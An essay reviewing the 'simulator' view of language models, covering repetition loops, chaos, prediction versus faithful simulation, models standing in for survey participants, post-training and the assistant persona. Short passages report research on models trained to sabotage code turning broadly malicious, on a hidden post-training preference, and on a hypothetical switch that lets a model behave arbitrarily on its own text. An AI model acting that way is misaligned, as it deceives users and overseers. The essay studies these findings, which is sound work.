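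This is the softmax formula divided through by the term for the loop's own token, so it is true of every model that uses softmax and is not a discovery about language models. The size of the gaps, however, has to be measured. Farid let GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small open models, continue 40 short prompts for 320 tokens, always taking the most probable token. Both ended in a loop for 37 of the 40 prompts. One of GPT-2's loops repeated "He was a man of great wealth and power."

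The well got deeper with every repetition at first, then levelled off. For GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap was 0.36 in the second repetition, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If each repetition had just one point of exit, with one competitor at that distance, the formula would give these chances of leaving:

| Repetition | Gap Δ | Chance of leaving at τ = 1 | Chance of leaving at τ = 0.5 |
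|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 41% | 33% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 2.6% | 0.07% |

Early on, halving the temperature makes little difference. By the twentieth repetition it makes escape nearly 40 times less likely.

Farid proved that if the gap kept growing in proportion to the number of repetitions, the model would have some chance of never leaving the loop, at any temperature. If the scores stabilize, the model eventually leaves with probability one. The measured gaps mostly levelled off, so these loops are not permanent when the program samples from the full distribution, though they can easily last until the text ends.

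For a loop that has levelled off, it is possible to work out the temperature at which the model has an even chance of staying for N repetitions. The chance of leaving in each repetition then has to be about ln 2/N. With m equally good exits at distance Δ, this gives

τ = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

For GPT-2, the best fit has Δ = 7.0 and ln m = 10.6. The temperature comes out at 0.51 for 16 repetitions and 0.39 for 1,024, and the fit is never off by more than 0.009. But the constants are hard to take literally, because they imply about 40,000 equally good exits at a distance of 7, whereas the smallest gaps typically levelled off at around 4.2. With a single exit at the measured gap, the formula overestimates the temperature by 37% for GPT-2 and 39% for Pythia-160M. It gets the shape of the curve right and ranks the loops well, but a model with one particle and one barrier is too simple, because much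 of the probability of escape comes from many unlikely tokens combined.

### Whether the picture helps to fix loops

If loops are like wells, a higher temperature should help the text escape them. Farid tested this on GPT-2 by raising the temperature whenever the program detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, the share of texts that ended in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still more repetitive than nearly all human writing. Another method, going back to the start of the loop and forbidding its first token there, removed all exact repetition at a temperature of 0.5, but 91% of the texts remained repetitive.

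A third controller adjusted the temperature after every token. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent by Farid's measures, which check for repetition and for how improbable the text is under another model. Fixing the temperature at 0.8 gave 82%. The controller's best result was ahead by about one text, and that lead disappeared when Farid left out the three prompts used to tune the controller. Farid attributes the controllers' results to their changing the noise rather than the context, where the trap is.

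The results of Chen and Wang fit this explanation. They studied DRY, a popular method that lowers the score of a token if it would extend a repeated passage. The penalty grows with the length of the match, but a match can't continue past a line break, a colon, a quotation mark or an asterisk. In a list of short records, matches stay short, so the penalty is too small to break a locked loop. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero. DRY's original penalty also lowers accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 percentage points. When the new penalty replaced it, the models kept their accuracy and only one of the 1,800 texts ran to the limit, but the models produced fewer new items in lists.

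So the view of text as a system with traps does have practical value, at least for loops. How far it extends beyond them is less clear. Farid's survey of about 200 papers marks each comparison as proved, measured or conjectured. These are some of the entries for generation:

| Idea from physics | What it would mean for generated text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a well | Leaving a repetition loop | Proved and measured |
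| Periodic orbit | A repetition loop | Measured |
| Phases, such as ice and water | Repetitive text at low temperatures, incoherent text at high ones | Measured |
| Basin of attraction | The set of prompts that lead into a loop | Conjectured |
| Long-lived but temporary state | A coherent stretch of text before it drifts | Conjectured |

Farid also lists weaknesses of the comparison. A forward pass has between 6 and about 100 layers, so ideas about long-run behavior apply to it only in a modified form. Training uses changing data and settings, so its rule is different at each step. During generation, the context keeps growing and never returns to an earlier state, so a loop is strictly a pattern in the recent tokens, not a return of the whole system. For example, after a dozen repetitions, GPT-2's hidden states came back to within about 1% of their earlier values but never matched them exactly.

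### Small changes and the word "chaos"

Jan K also borrowed terms for how a text responds to small changes. In an attractor sequence, similar contexts lead to similar continuations. In a chaotic sequence they lead to very different ones. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ. If two runs start a small distance d₀ apart and their distance after t steps is about

d(t) = d₀ exp(λt)

then λ is positive for a chaotic system and negative for one that forgets the difference. For text, the definition needs a distance between meanings, and Jan K suggested using software that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The essay gave examples but no measurements of the exponent, and Jan K acknowledged that a phrase like "attractor landscape" solves nothing by itself. In this form the terms are metaphors.

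In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network and measured the effects. They worked mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they always took the most probable token so that sampling added no randomness. At first, both runs in a pair produced the same words, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes even shrank. Eventually two candidate tokens had almost equal scores, and the small difference between the runs was enough to reverse their order. From that token on, the contexts differed and the texts quickly separated. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

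To find out what carries the difference forward, they limited how far back the model could attend. When each position could attend only to itself, the texts never separated. With an intermediate window, the texts also stayed together, because the altered prompt left the window while the two runs were still producing the same words. With a large window, the texts did separate, after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward, though the experiments on whole texts used very few models.

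Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signs of chaos. The sensitivity is real, but it doesn't follow the formula above. The distance grew in jumps rather than smoothly, and they could not obtain a reliable value for λ. Farid likewise lists the separation of nearby texts as measured but the exponent as not yet measured.

There is reason to expect this if the text is the state, because chaos in the strict sense requires differences that can start out as small as one likes, and two texts can't differ by less than one token. No prompt corresponds to the altered numbers in the experiment, so its tiny changes were not changes to the text. Something similar can happen in ordinary use, because hardware rounding errors sometimes make a model give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. Two texts that separate can both be likely continuations of the same prompt,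 so separation doesn't mean that either has gone wrong. Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether errors build up over a long rollout, which is a question about accuracy.

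## Why accurate prediction need not give a faithful simulation

The simulator essay argues that a model which predicts text well enough will also write texts that unfold as real ones do. The argument multiplies probabilities correctly, but its conclusion holds only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Even then, the model's output is only guaranteed to match the training text, which may not match the world. Within months, critics had examples of models that predict well but simulate poorly.

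### Many possible writers, one text

The critic who objected to calling the text a Markov chain also gave the example of a news story that opens "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". A simulation of one particular world would have one newspaper, one reporter and one date. A language model continuing the story has not fixed any of these, and its probabilities have to allow for everyone who might have written the sentence. From a few samples, the critic estimated that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gave a probability of about 90% that the story came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Many tokens later, that probability might reach 100% and the model still couldn't identify which of the paper's writers it was. The critic therefore prefers to call the model a predictor.

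On this view, the probability of a token is an average over the possible sources h, each weighted by how likely it is given the context:

p(token) = Σₕ P(h) × p(token | h)

Suppose *The Onion* has a weight of 0.9 and would continue with "sources" 60% of the time, while other papers would 20% of the time. The model should then give "sources" a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the program draws "sources", the weight of *The Onion* rises to 0.54/0.56, or about 0.96.

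Defenders of the essay replied that this was what they had meant. In their view, the model simulates a range of possible worlds, and the range narrows as the text grows. The critic accepted this as a reading of the essay but thought people usually mean something else by "simulation".

The program draws one token from a prediction that averages over possible writers, and the next forward pass takes that token into account, so averaging is not the serious defect it would be if the program printed the average. Suppose half of all writers spell "colour" with a "u" and half without. A model that ignored the earlier text would mix the two spellings in three out of four texts that use the word three times. A model that uses the context picks a spelling at random the first time and then keeps to it. With a perfect predictor, drawing token by token gives every text the same probability as picking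 a writer at random and letting that person write, so nobody could tell from the finished texts which method had produced them.

A chatbot can faithfully simulate the transcript of a game of twenty questions without simulating a player who has an object in mind. Suppose there are eight equally popular objects and each answer rules out half of those that remain. A person picks one at the start. The chatbot has only the answers so far, so if the user gives up after two answers, it still has two objects to choose from. Over many finished games, the person and the chatbot each name every object an eighth of the time. The difference shows only when someone rewinds the game and asks for the last reply again, which is an intervention in the sense of the causal abstraction test. The person would name the same object, but the chatbot might name the other one. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot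 to a performer in improvisational theatre, as opposed to an actor who has studied a part in advance.

A model that improvises its answers could get them slightly wrong and reach a point where no object fits them all, whereas a player with a real object in mind can always name one that does.

### Small errors in a long text

The same critic's second objection concerns models that are nearly right. The example is a language model with an added token that never occurs in the training text. Until the new token appears, it has a probability of 1% at every step, and every other token has 99% of its original probability. Once it appears, the model repeats it forever.

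On real text, the only change is that each true token now has 0.99 times its former probability. This raises the loss by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token, which is small compared with the best possible model's loss of 0.61 in the earlier example with "all" and "the". In a rollout of 1,000 tokens, however, the new token appears with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. Half of all rollouts are ruined within 69 tokens.

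The loss is an average per token, while a rollout has to get through every token in turn. Lower error rates help, but they have to be very low:

| Chance of the new token at each step | Extra loss per token | Chance that 1,000 tokens stay free of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 99% |

So the essay's claim that rollouts get harder to tell from real documents as the loss falls is safe only for texts of a fixed length. A text ten times as long needs an error rate about ten times lower to be equally hard to tell from a real document.

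The example is contrived in that the text never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that a model goes wrong with a probability of 1% per token but returns to normal after five tokens on average. By the balancing argument used for the two-token model, it then spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2) of its time in error, or just under 5%, however long the text is. For a real model, it therefore matters whether the text recovers from its mistakes or gets stuck in them. Real text does get stuck in repetition loops, which the critic cited without being sure that such mistakes cause them.

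In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Barnes expected that models of the time, generating text without human intervention, would drift fairly soon into text unlike anything in their training. One reason to expect this is that models trained with teacher forcing get no practice at continuing after their own mistakes. A reader replied that people had helped a good deal with the long GPT-3 texts behind the essay, by choosing among branches or changing the prompt. If so, those texts are weak evidence about what the model does without help.

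Barnes added that later models would probably recognise text written by a language model, and might then imitate the older models whose output is in their training data. The critic's other example, which uses a cryptographic hash, shows why the loss would not prevent this. A cryptographic hash is a fixed procedure that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every training text are the hash of the next 30, which are random.

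Suppose the first 30 tokens of every real text are a hash of the next 30. When a model reads a real text, it can compute the hash of tokens 31 to 60 and check that it matches tokens 1 to 30. When the model writes, it has to produce the hash first and then find 30 tokens that fit it, which is infeasible. The best it can do is choose each token at random, which, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, would produce a match about once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. After 60 tokens, the model could therefore distinguish real texts from its own almost perfectly. It could behave normally on real texts and in any way at all on its own without changing its pretraining loss.

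This proves that a low loss does not guarantee good rollouts. It doesn't show that training produces models with such a switch, and nothing in pretraining rewards one. But ordinary text contains milder cases of the same imbalance, such as factoring puzzles, whose answers are easier to check than to find.

Neither example applies to a perfect predictor, which would give the new token a probability of exactly zero and produce the 30 tokens that fit the hash. If a model's probabilities are right after every context that occurs in real text, and the program samples from them unaltered, each sampled token leads to another context that occurs in real text, so the probabilities remain right to the end. No actual model has the right probabilities after every such context.

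Even a perfect predictor would be faithful only to text. If an exact prompt never appeared in the training data, there is no fact about what followed it, and the nearest thing to a right answer is what would have followed if someone had put it there. If the prompt asks for the result of an experiment too expensive to run, that text might well be a made-up result. For the same reason, an ideal model imitating a computer's terminal need not produce the computer's real passwords, though Barnes had met people who thought one could break into a computer this way.

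### Invented posts and films

A model can also invent the contents of a missing text. In Barnes's example, the prompt introduces a blog post about language models but includes only its title, "The Future Of NLP", and then asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model answers that the post mentions rapid progress over the past few decades and applications such as machine translation.

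This makes sense as a prediction, because many pages in the training data have lost an image or a block of text that later sentences discuss. It makes less sense as a person's report of what is in the prompt. A reader objected that they would have done the same as the model, since the prompt never says that the title is the whole post. The reader is right about the prompt, but this also supports Barnes's explanation, because the model has to guess which kind of document it is in, and documents with missing text are more common than documents in which someone asks about a post that doesn't exist.

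Barnes thought a model could be trained to tell whether it was copying a quotation from earlier in the context or making one up. The two require different computation, so there should be a difference for training to work on. Someone had told Barnes that no training could teach this, since the model simulates a person reading a web page in both cases. Here, imagining a simulated reader led to a worse prediction than thinking about the network.

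Armstrong (2023), in *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, asked ChatGPT to review nonexistent films as fictional characters known for telling the truth, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. The characters reviewed the films rather than saying they hadn't seen them. Armstrong's explanation is that people who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it, and that people rarely ask about films that don't exist. In the training text, a question about a film therefore usually comes with an opinion. ChatGPT resisted inventing details about a made-up website, but it invented them when Armstrong asked it to compare that site with a second made-up one.

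Several readers replied that the model was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is fictional, so no world is more correct than another. The trouble with this reply is that it can be used to defend almost any output. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025), part of a series of posts on simulators and agents, offers a useful standard for such cases, which is that a legitimate refinement of a theory makes new, testable predictions. The circles that astronomers added to save an Earth-centred universe failed this standard because they only explained observations after the fact.

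By that standard, the reply is worth keeping because it yields predictions. If the model continues as though the film exists, Spock's later remarks should fit the plot he has described, and a prompt stating that no such film was ever made should change his answer. But nobody could have used the reply to predict beforehand which world the model would simulate. That prediction requires Armstrong's facts about who posts what online.

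A character's honesty is weak evidence of whether the text is true. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot, trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, that names France as the champions. A helpful, well-informed person would know the right answer or admit to being unsure. The chatbot plays such a person speaking in 2018, and its answer is wrong without being either an honest mistake or a lie.

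### Simulated people

Psychologists and social scientists have tested the simulation claim in practice by using models in place of human participants. If this works, a researcher can try out a survey in minutes. Researchers can check the models' answers by asking real people the same questions.

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that these scenarios were too close to the training text to be a real test. They reworded 30 of them, changing a few words in each to alter the meaning a lot. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely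 unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

On the original scenarios, every model had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between about 0.5 and 0.64. The models had changed their ratings much less than people had:

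| Rater | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |

People's average rating for cutting off a beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when the purpose was a shave, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated both about 3.8.

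Schröder and colleagues go too far in concluding that models generalise by similarity of wording and not of meaning. When a trap for stray cats became a trap for rats, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, moving in the same direction as people's ratings and more than half as much. For Llama and Centaur, the gap to people in the first column was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although a separate comparison of regression lines did find a difference. Some of the new scenarios are very strange, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed widely about how to rate them. The experiment is still a good one because it tests whether a model's output changes as a person's would when the input changes, and a model can fail that test even if it matches people closely on familiar questions.

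They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't settle how well a model can do in a particular area such as American opinion surveys, where the best evidence for models comes from. Bickley, an economist, describes a study in *Nature* in which Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents, showed it the messages that the real participants had seen, and compared its answers across conditions. An earlier version of the study, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.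 The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had learned something general about how Americans respond to messages. But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation can't show this, because predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with actual effects of 1, 2 and 3. Interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, are also harder to reproduce than main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

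A model can predict people's answers well but the effect of a message badly. Suppose the average answer on a 100-point scale is 50 without a message and 53 with it, so the effect is 3 points. A simulation that gives 60 and 63 is off by 10 points both times but gets the effect exactly right. Another that gives 50 and 60 is closer to the real answers on average, but its effect of 10 points is more than three times the real one.

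Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small models on records of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on messages about climate change. The models predicted each person's answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points against 23 to 24. But their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large as the regressions' errors, at about 9 points against 4. Showing the models real answers from similar people improved their predictions of individual answers but made their estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effect on climate-friendly actions rose from 8 points to 44.

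Part of the reason seems to be that the simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action in the human data, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The three models were cheap and are now old, so current models may make errors of a different size. The distinction between accurate prediction and faithful simulation still applies, however, and someone who picks a simulator by how well it predicts single answers may pick the wrong one. The critics drew the same distinction for text in general.

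Training on human behaviour gives better results. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes how Centaur was trained on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and then predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. In most of these comparisons, the model saw what the person had done so far, as in teacher forcing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also describes a rollout in which Centaur's developers had it play a two-step decision game, continuing from its own choices. Some people plan ahead in this game and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur's games showed a similar mix, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first move. This is only one task, but it is the right kind of test for a simulation. Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition,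 which would count against the internal reading but not against the text reading.

The newest and strongest result comes from *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026). It describes Chiron, a model trained on personal writing, questionnaires and 63 social science experiments, then tested on 15 other experiments. The paper measures effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within a group. General-purpose models do badly on this measure because their simulated people resemble each other too much. For example, if a message moves the average answer by half a point, d is 0.25 when people's answers have a spread of 2, but 2.5 when the simulated answers have a spread of 0.2.

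Participants' individual answers are rarely public, so Ye and colleagues invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads, and trained Chiron on those. On 25 effects from the new experiments, Chiron's average error in effect size (d) was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for leading general models. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 90% of the time. This is a large improvement, but an error of 0.22 is still about the size of what psychologists call a small effect. Individuals are harder to predict than groups. Chiron picked the right answer for a particular person 50% of the time, compared with 39% to 42% for the general models.

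Such a simulation can be more useful than only asking people, even if it has to be checked against people each time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and Sun, 2026) describes a method in which the researcher asks a smaller number of real people, measures how far off the simulated answers are, and corrects for the error. Under stated assumptions, the result is valid even if the simulation is poor, and a good simulation makes it more precise for the same money. The researcher therefore doesn't have to assume that accurate prediction in the past guarantees a faithful simulation now.

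### What post-training does to the analogy

Most studies that simulate people use assistant models because these models follow instructions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether assistants are a good choice. They assembled transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual responses. In almost every comparison, the base model did better than the assistant made from it. The differences were small on average (an effect size d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason), but in Alibaba's Qwen family they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved with each generation.

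Adding a description of the participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to predictions for individuals. Binz and colleagues also found that assistants name the most common human response less often than base models do. Overconfidence alone would not cause this difference, so it cannot fully explain why assistants do worse.

The mathematics of post-training gives a reason to expect such a gap. When the goal is a high expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the earlier model p₀, the best possible new model is

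p(text) = p₀(text) × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a sum 20% of the time because people often get it wrong, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.25, the new model gives the right answer 93% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 99.98% of the time, and the base model's 20% has almost no influence. As a model of how people do sums it has become much worse, and as a calculator much better.

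Strictly speaking, the essay's argument fails for post-trained models, because matching the training text no longer gives the best score. Its reasons for not classing models as oracles are also weaker, since a chatbot trained to answer correctly is fairly close to one. Post-training also trains a model on its own rollouts, so it may learn to recover from its mistakes. Its texts then stay coherent for longer, but they are less like anything people would have written.

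The damage comes from what developers reward, not from further training itself. Centaur was trained further on human choices and predicted them better than its base model did, even in tasks it had not seen (d = 0.28).

### The assistant as a character

Because the formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, a text with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability afterward, and texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. This fits the idea that post-training selects from what a base model can already produce. Several writers have argued that an assistant such as Claude is therefore still a character in a text.

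Developers created the first assistant characters by giving a base model a prompt with fourteen sample conversations between a person and a helpful AI, then letting it continue a fifteenth. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that the character had very little content at first, and that models filled it in partly from whatever people were writing about language models. One reader replied that people also grow into a character, but they build it around needs they already have, whereas the model has no needs to build on.

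*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states the idea more definitely. According to the paper, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one should ask what sort of character would respond that way. For example, a model trained to insert security holes into code without being asked may also start to talk about harming people. The explanation is that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The broader malice does not appear if the user's request in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code.

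That comparison is the best evidence in the paper, because the model learns to write much the same code in both cases and only the implied character differs. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. We would not expect this if post-training only built habits.

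Other evidence fits less well. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, told the user it was incorrect, then retracted that. No ordinary character behaves like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a sensible Assistant and failing, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water. They may be right, but their explanation is close to the kind of defence that WillPetillo and colleagues warn about. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and other behaviour counts as a bug, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

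Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask, usually pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters, for instance to keep the user engaged, although no single character has that aim.

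One of their experiments suggests that the picture of a neutral operating system is too simple. They wrote a user's message that offered two tasks depending on a coin toss: a probability problem for heads, or a program to work out how best to poison a city's water for tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, whereas the base model was close to even over many versions of the test. The coin toss is in the user's part of the text, where the Assistant is not speaking, but the model still favored the result the Assistant would prefer. By the standard that Simmons proposed for coins, post-training has made the simulation unfaithful.

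In the same paper, however, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the markers of a conversation. It continued with the formatting code of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. This is evidence against a hidden agent with steady aims of its own, at least in ordinary cases.

The answer could also change with more training. The reward formula assumes a limit on how far training moves the model, and developers have been doing more post-training each year. Anthropic lists as an open question whether heavier post-training will make assistants less like characters. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less accurate during 2025. But nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* reports that assistants seem less like one consistent character as models become more capable, though its title calls these observations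 subjective. Neither side gives measurements. As WillPetillo and colleagues describe it, simulator theory allows for such a change because its conclusions depend on how developers train the model.

None of these views requires the character reading, on which the model is, or contains, the person who seems to speak. The usual evidence for that reading is that assistants talk about themselves fluently, with feelings and a point of view, but this can't help us decide whether it is right. A base model trained on millions of diaries, novels and forum posts would write such sentences whether or not anyone was behind them. Some of what assistants say about themselves is plainly false. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model managing a vending machine told a customer it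 would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

A person who said these things would be lying or deluded, but they are unsurprising in a text that continues in the manner of human writing. Shanahan and colleagues go further and argue that there is no true voice behind the roles, so a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has only brought out another role. Their argument concerns base models, and the coin experiment suggests that post-training can give a network stable preferences that show up outside the Assistant's own lines, though such preferences fall far short of making the network a person.

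Better evidence would have to come from inside the network. Anthropic has found a direction in the hidden states of several models that is associated with Assistant-like behaviour. When a model's states move away from this direction, its text tends to drift towards other characters, and researchers can reduce the drift by preventing that movement. This meets part of the test for the character reading, but only for one trait rather than a whole person.

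## Whether the model simulates anything while it computes one token

On the internal reading, a model computes the next token by simulating whatever would produce the text. For this to be true, changes in the hidden states from layer to layer must imitate changes in something else, such as a writer's train of thought or the movement of objects in a story.

### Solving a problem or replaying a writer

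The critical review of the simulator essay argues against this reading. The reviewer calls something a simulator if it predicts a system by applying a learned transition rule forwards in time until it reaches the moment of interest. The reviewer would be surprised if GPT-4 predicted text this way, and gives three examples where it seems unlikely: a hash followed by its source text, a hard arithmetic problem, and a difficult geography question.

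The hash is the clearest case where simulating the writer would not help the model. Suppose a web page gives a hash and then the text from which someone computed it. That person had the text first, computed the hash, and pasted the two in the opposite order. A simulation of the person would need the text at the start, but the text is what the model has to predict. Reversing a good hash is also infeasible, so the example is about what the task demands rather than what models do. In the more ordinary case of the geography question, a model can retrieve a fact from its weights without representing anyone who is remembering it.

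The reviewer compares the model to an actor in a historical film. The actor thinks about the period, notices that a scene will be difficult, and may solve a problem with modern knowledge before turning the solution into something the character could have thought of. Very little of this simulates the character's thinking. The reviewer expects that language models also do some simulation, but much more problem-solving.

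The review draws on an earlier argument that predicting a writer can be harder than being one. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that anyone can make up a nonsense word, but a predictor would have to know a great deal about the speaker to give that word a probability of 20% beforehand. A predictor also has to forecast experimental results that scientists only have to report. People make mistakes without trying to, but an actress playing them has to work out which mistakes they would make, and doing this correctly doesn't make her equally error-prone. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

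The examples do show that the log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. This matters because the reviewer had seen people use the essay to argue that models could never outperform humans at various tasks, including some where models already did. But the examples don't show how a model makes its predictions. A review posted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that the title is about what the models are, while the text only establishes what task they are trained on. The objection is correct, since an eclipse table and a step-by-step calculation can give the same prediction.

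One reader agreed with the reviewer that models are predictors and probably don't step a simulation forwards, but thought the essay's main point would still hold with a different word: language models fit none of the older categories, such as oracles and tools, and few people in 2014 expected that fitting a curve to the text of the internet would copy so much human ability. The reviewer answered that most of the essay's sentences make no sense without the idea of simulation, and quoted several about rollouts and about evolving a process through time. But those sentences are about adding tokens to a text, so the reviewer has a good case against the idea that the model simulates something while computing one token, but not against most of the essay.

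### Eight swaps of three cups

Whether models replay anything internally is partly an experimental question, and shuffled objects are a convenient way to study it. Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time, eight times. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow along:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | BAC |
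| 2 | second and third | BCA |
| 3 | first and second | CBA |
| 4 | first and third | ABC |
| 5 | second and third | ACB |
| 6 | first and second | CAB |
| 7 | first and third | BAC |
| 8 | second and third | BCA |

This takes eight steps, and none of them can start before the previous one has finished.

Someone who has the whole list of swaps can get the answer in three rounds by combining neighbours. In the first round, swaps 1 and 2 together turn ABC into BCA, a left shift that moves the first cup to the end and the others one place to the left. Each of the other pairs (3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8) would turn ABC into CAB, a right shift. In the second round, the left shift and the right shift after it cancel out, and the remaining two right shifts combine into one left shift, because there are three cups.

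| Round | Swaps combined | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | left, right, right, right |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | no change, left |
| 3 | 1–8 | left |

A left shift turns ABC into BCA, the same answer as before. The method works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. A network that processes every position in parallel can do all the combinations within a round at once. A hundred swaps take seven rounds, whereas following them one per layer would take a hundred layers.

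In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied which method trained models use. They further trained small language models, mainly one with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the current arrangement without writing out intermediate steps.

One of their methods was to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some fact from a model's hidden states, in this case the current arrangement. The number of positions where the arrangement was readable roughly doubled with each layer, as expected if the model combined neighbouring shuffles. If the model had followed the shuffles one per layer, that number would have grown by one with each layer.

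A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, so Li and colleagues also used activation patching, which means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a sequence, then on a copy with a different first shuffle, which changed the final answer. During the second run, they replaced one layer's hidden states for the beginning of the sequence with those from the first run. In early layers, replacing a short beginning restored the original answer. In later layers, the beginning they had to replace was exponentially longer, because the model had already passed the information about the first shuffle further along. This is the pattern expected if the model combines shuffles in groups. They found no evidence that any model followed the shuffles one by one or handled them all at once in a fixed number of layers.

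The models had learned two versions of the method. Some used what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which only combines neighbours. Others first used their early layers to work out parity, which is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. After an even number of swaps, three cups can only be in the order ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. These models then chose among the remaining orders by combining groups. Which version a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and its earlier training, but sometimes just on the order of the training examples.

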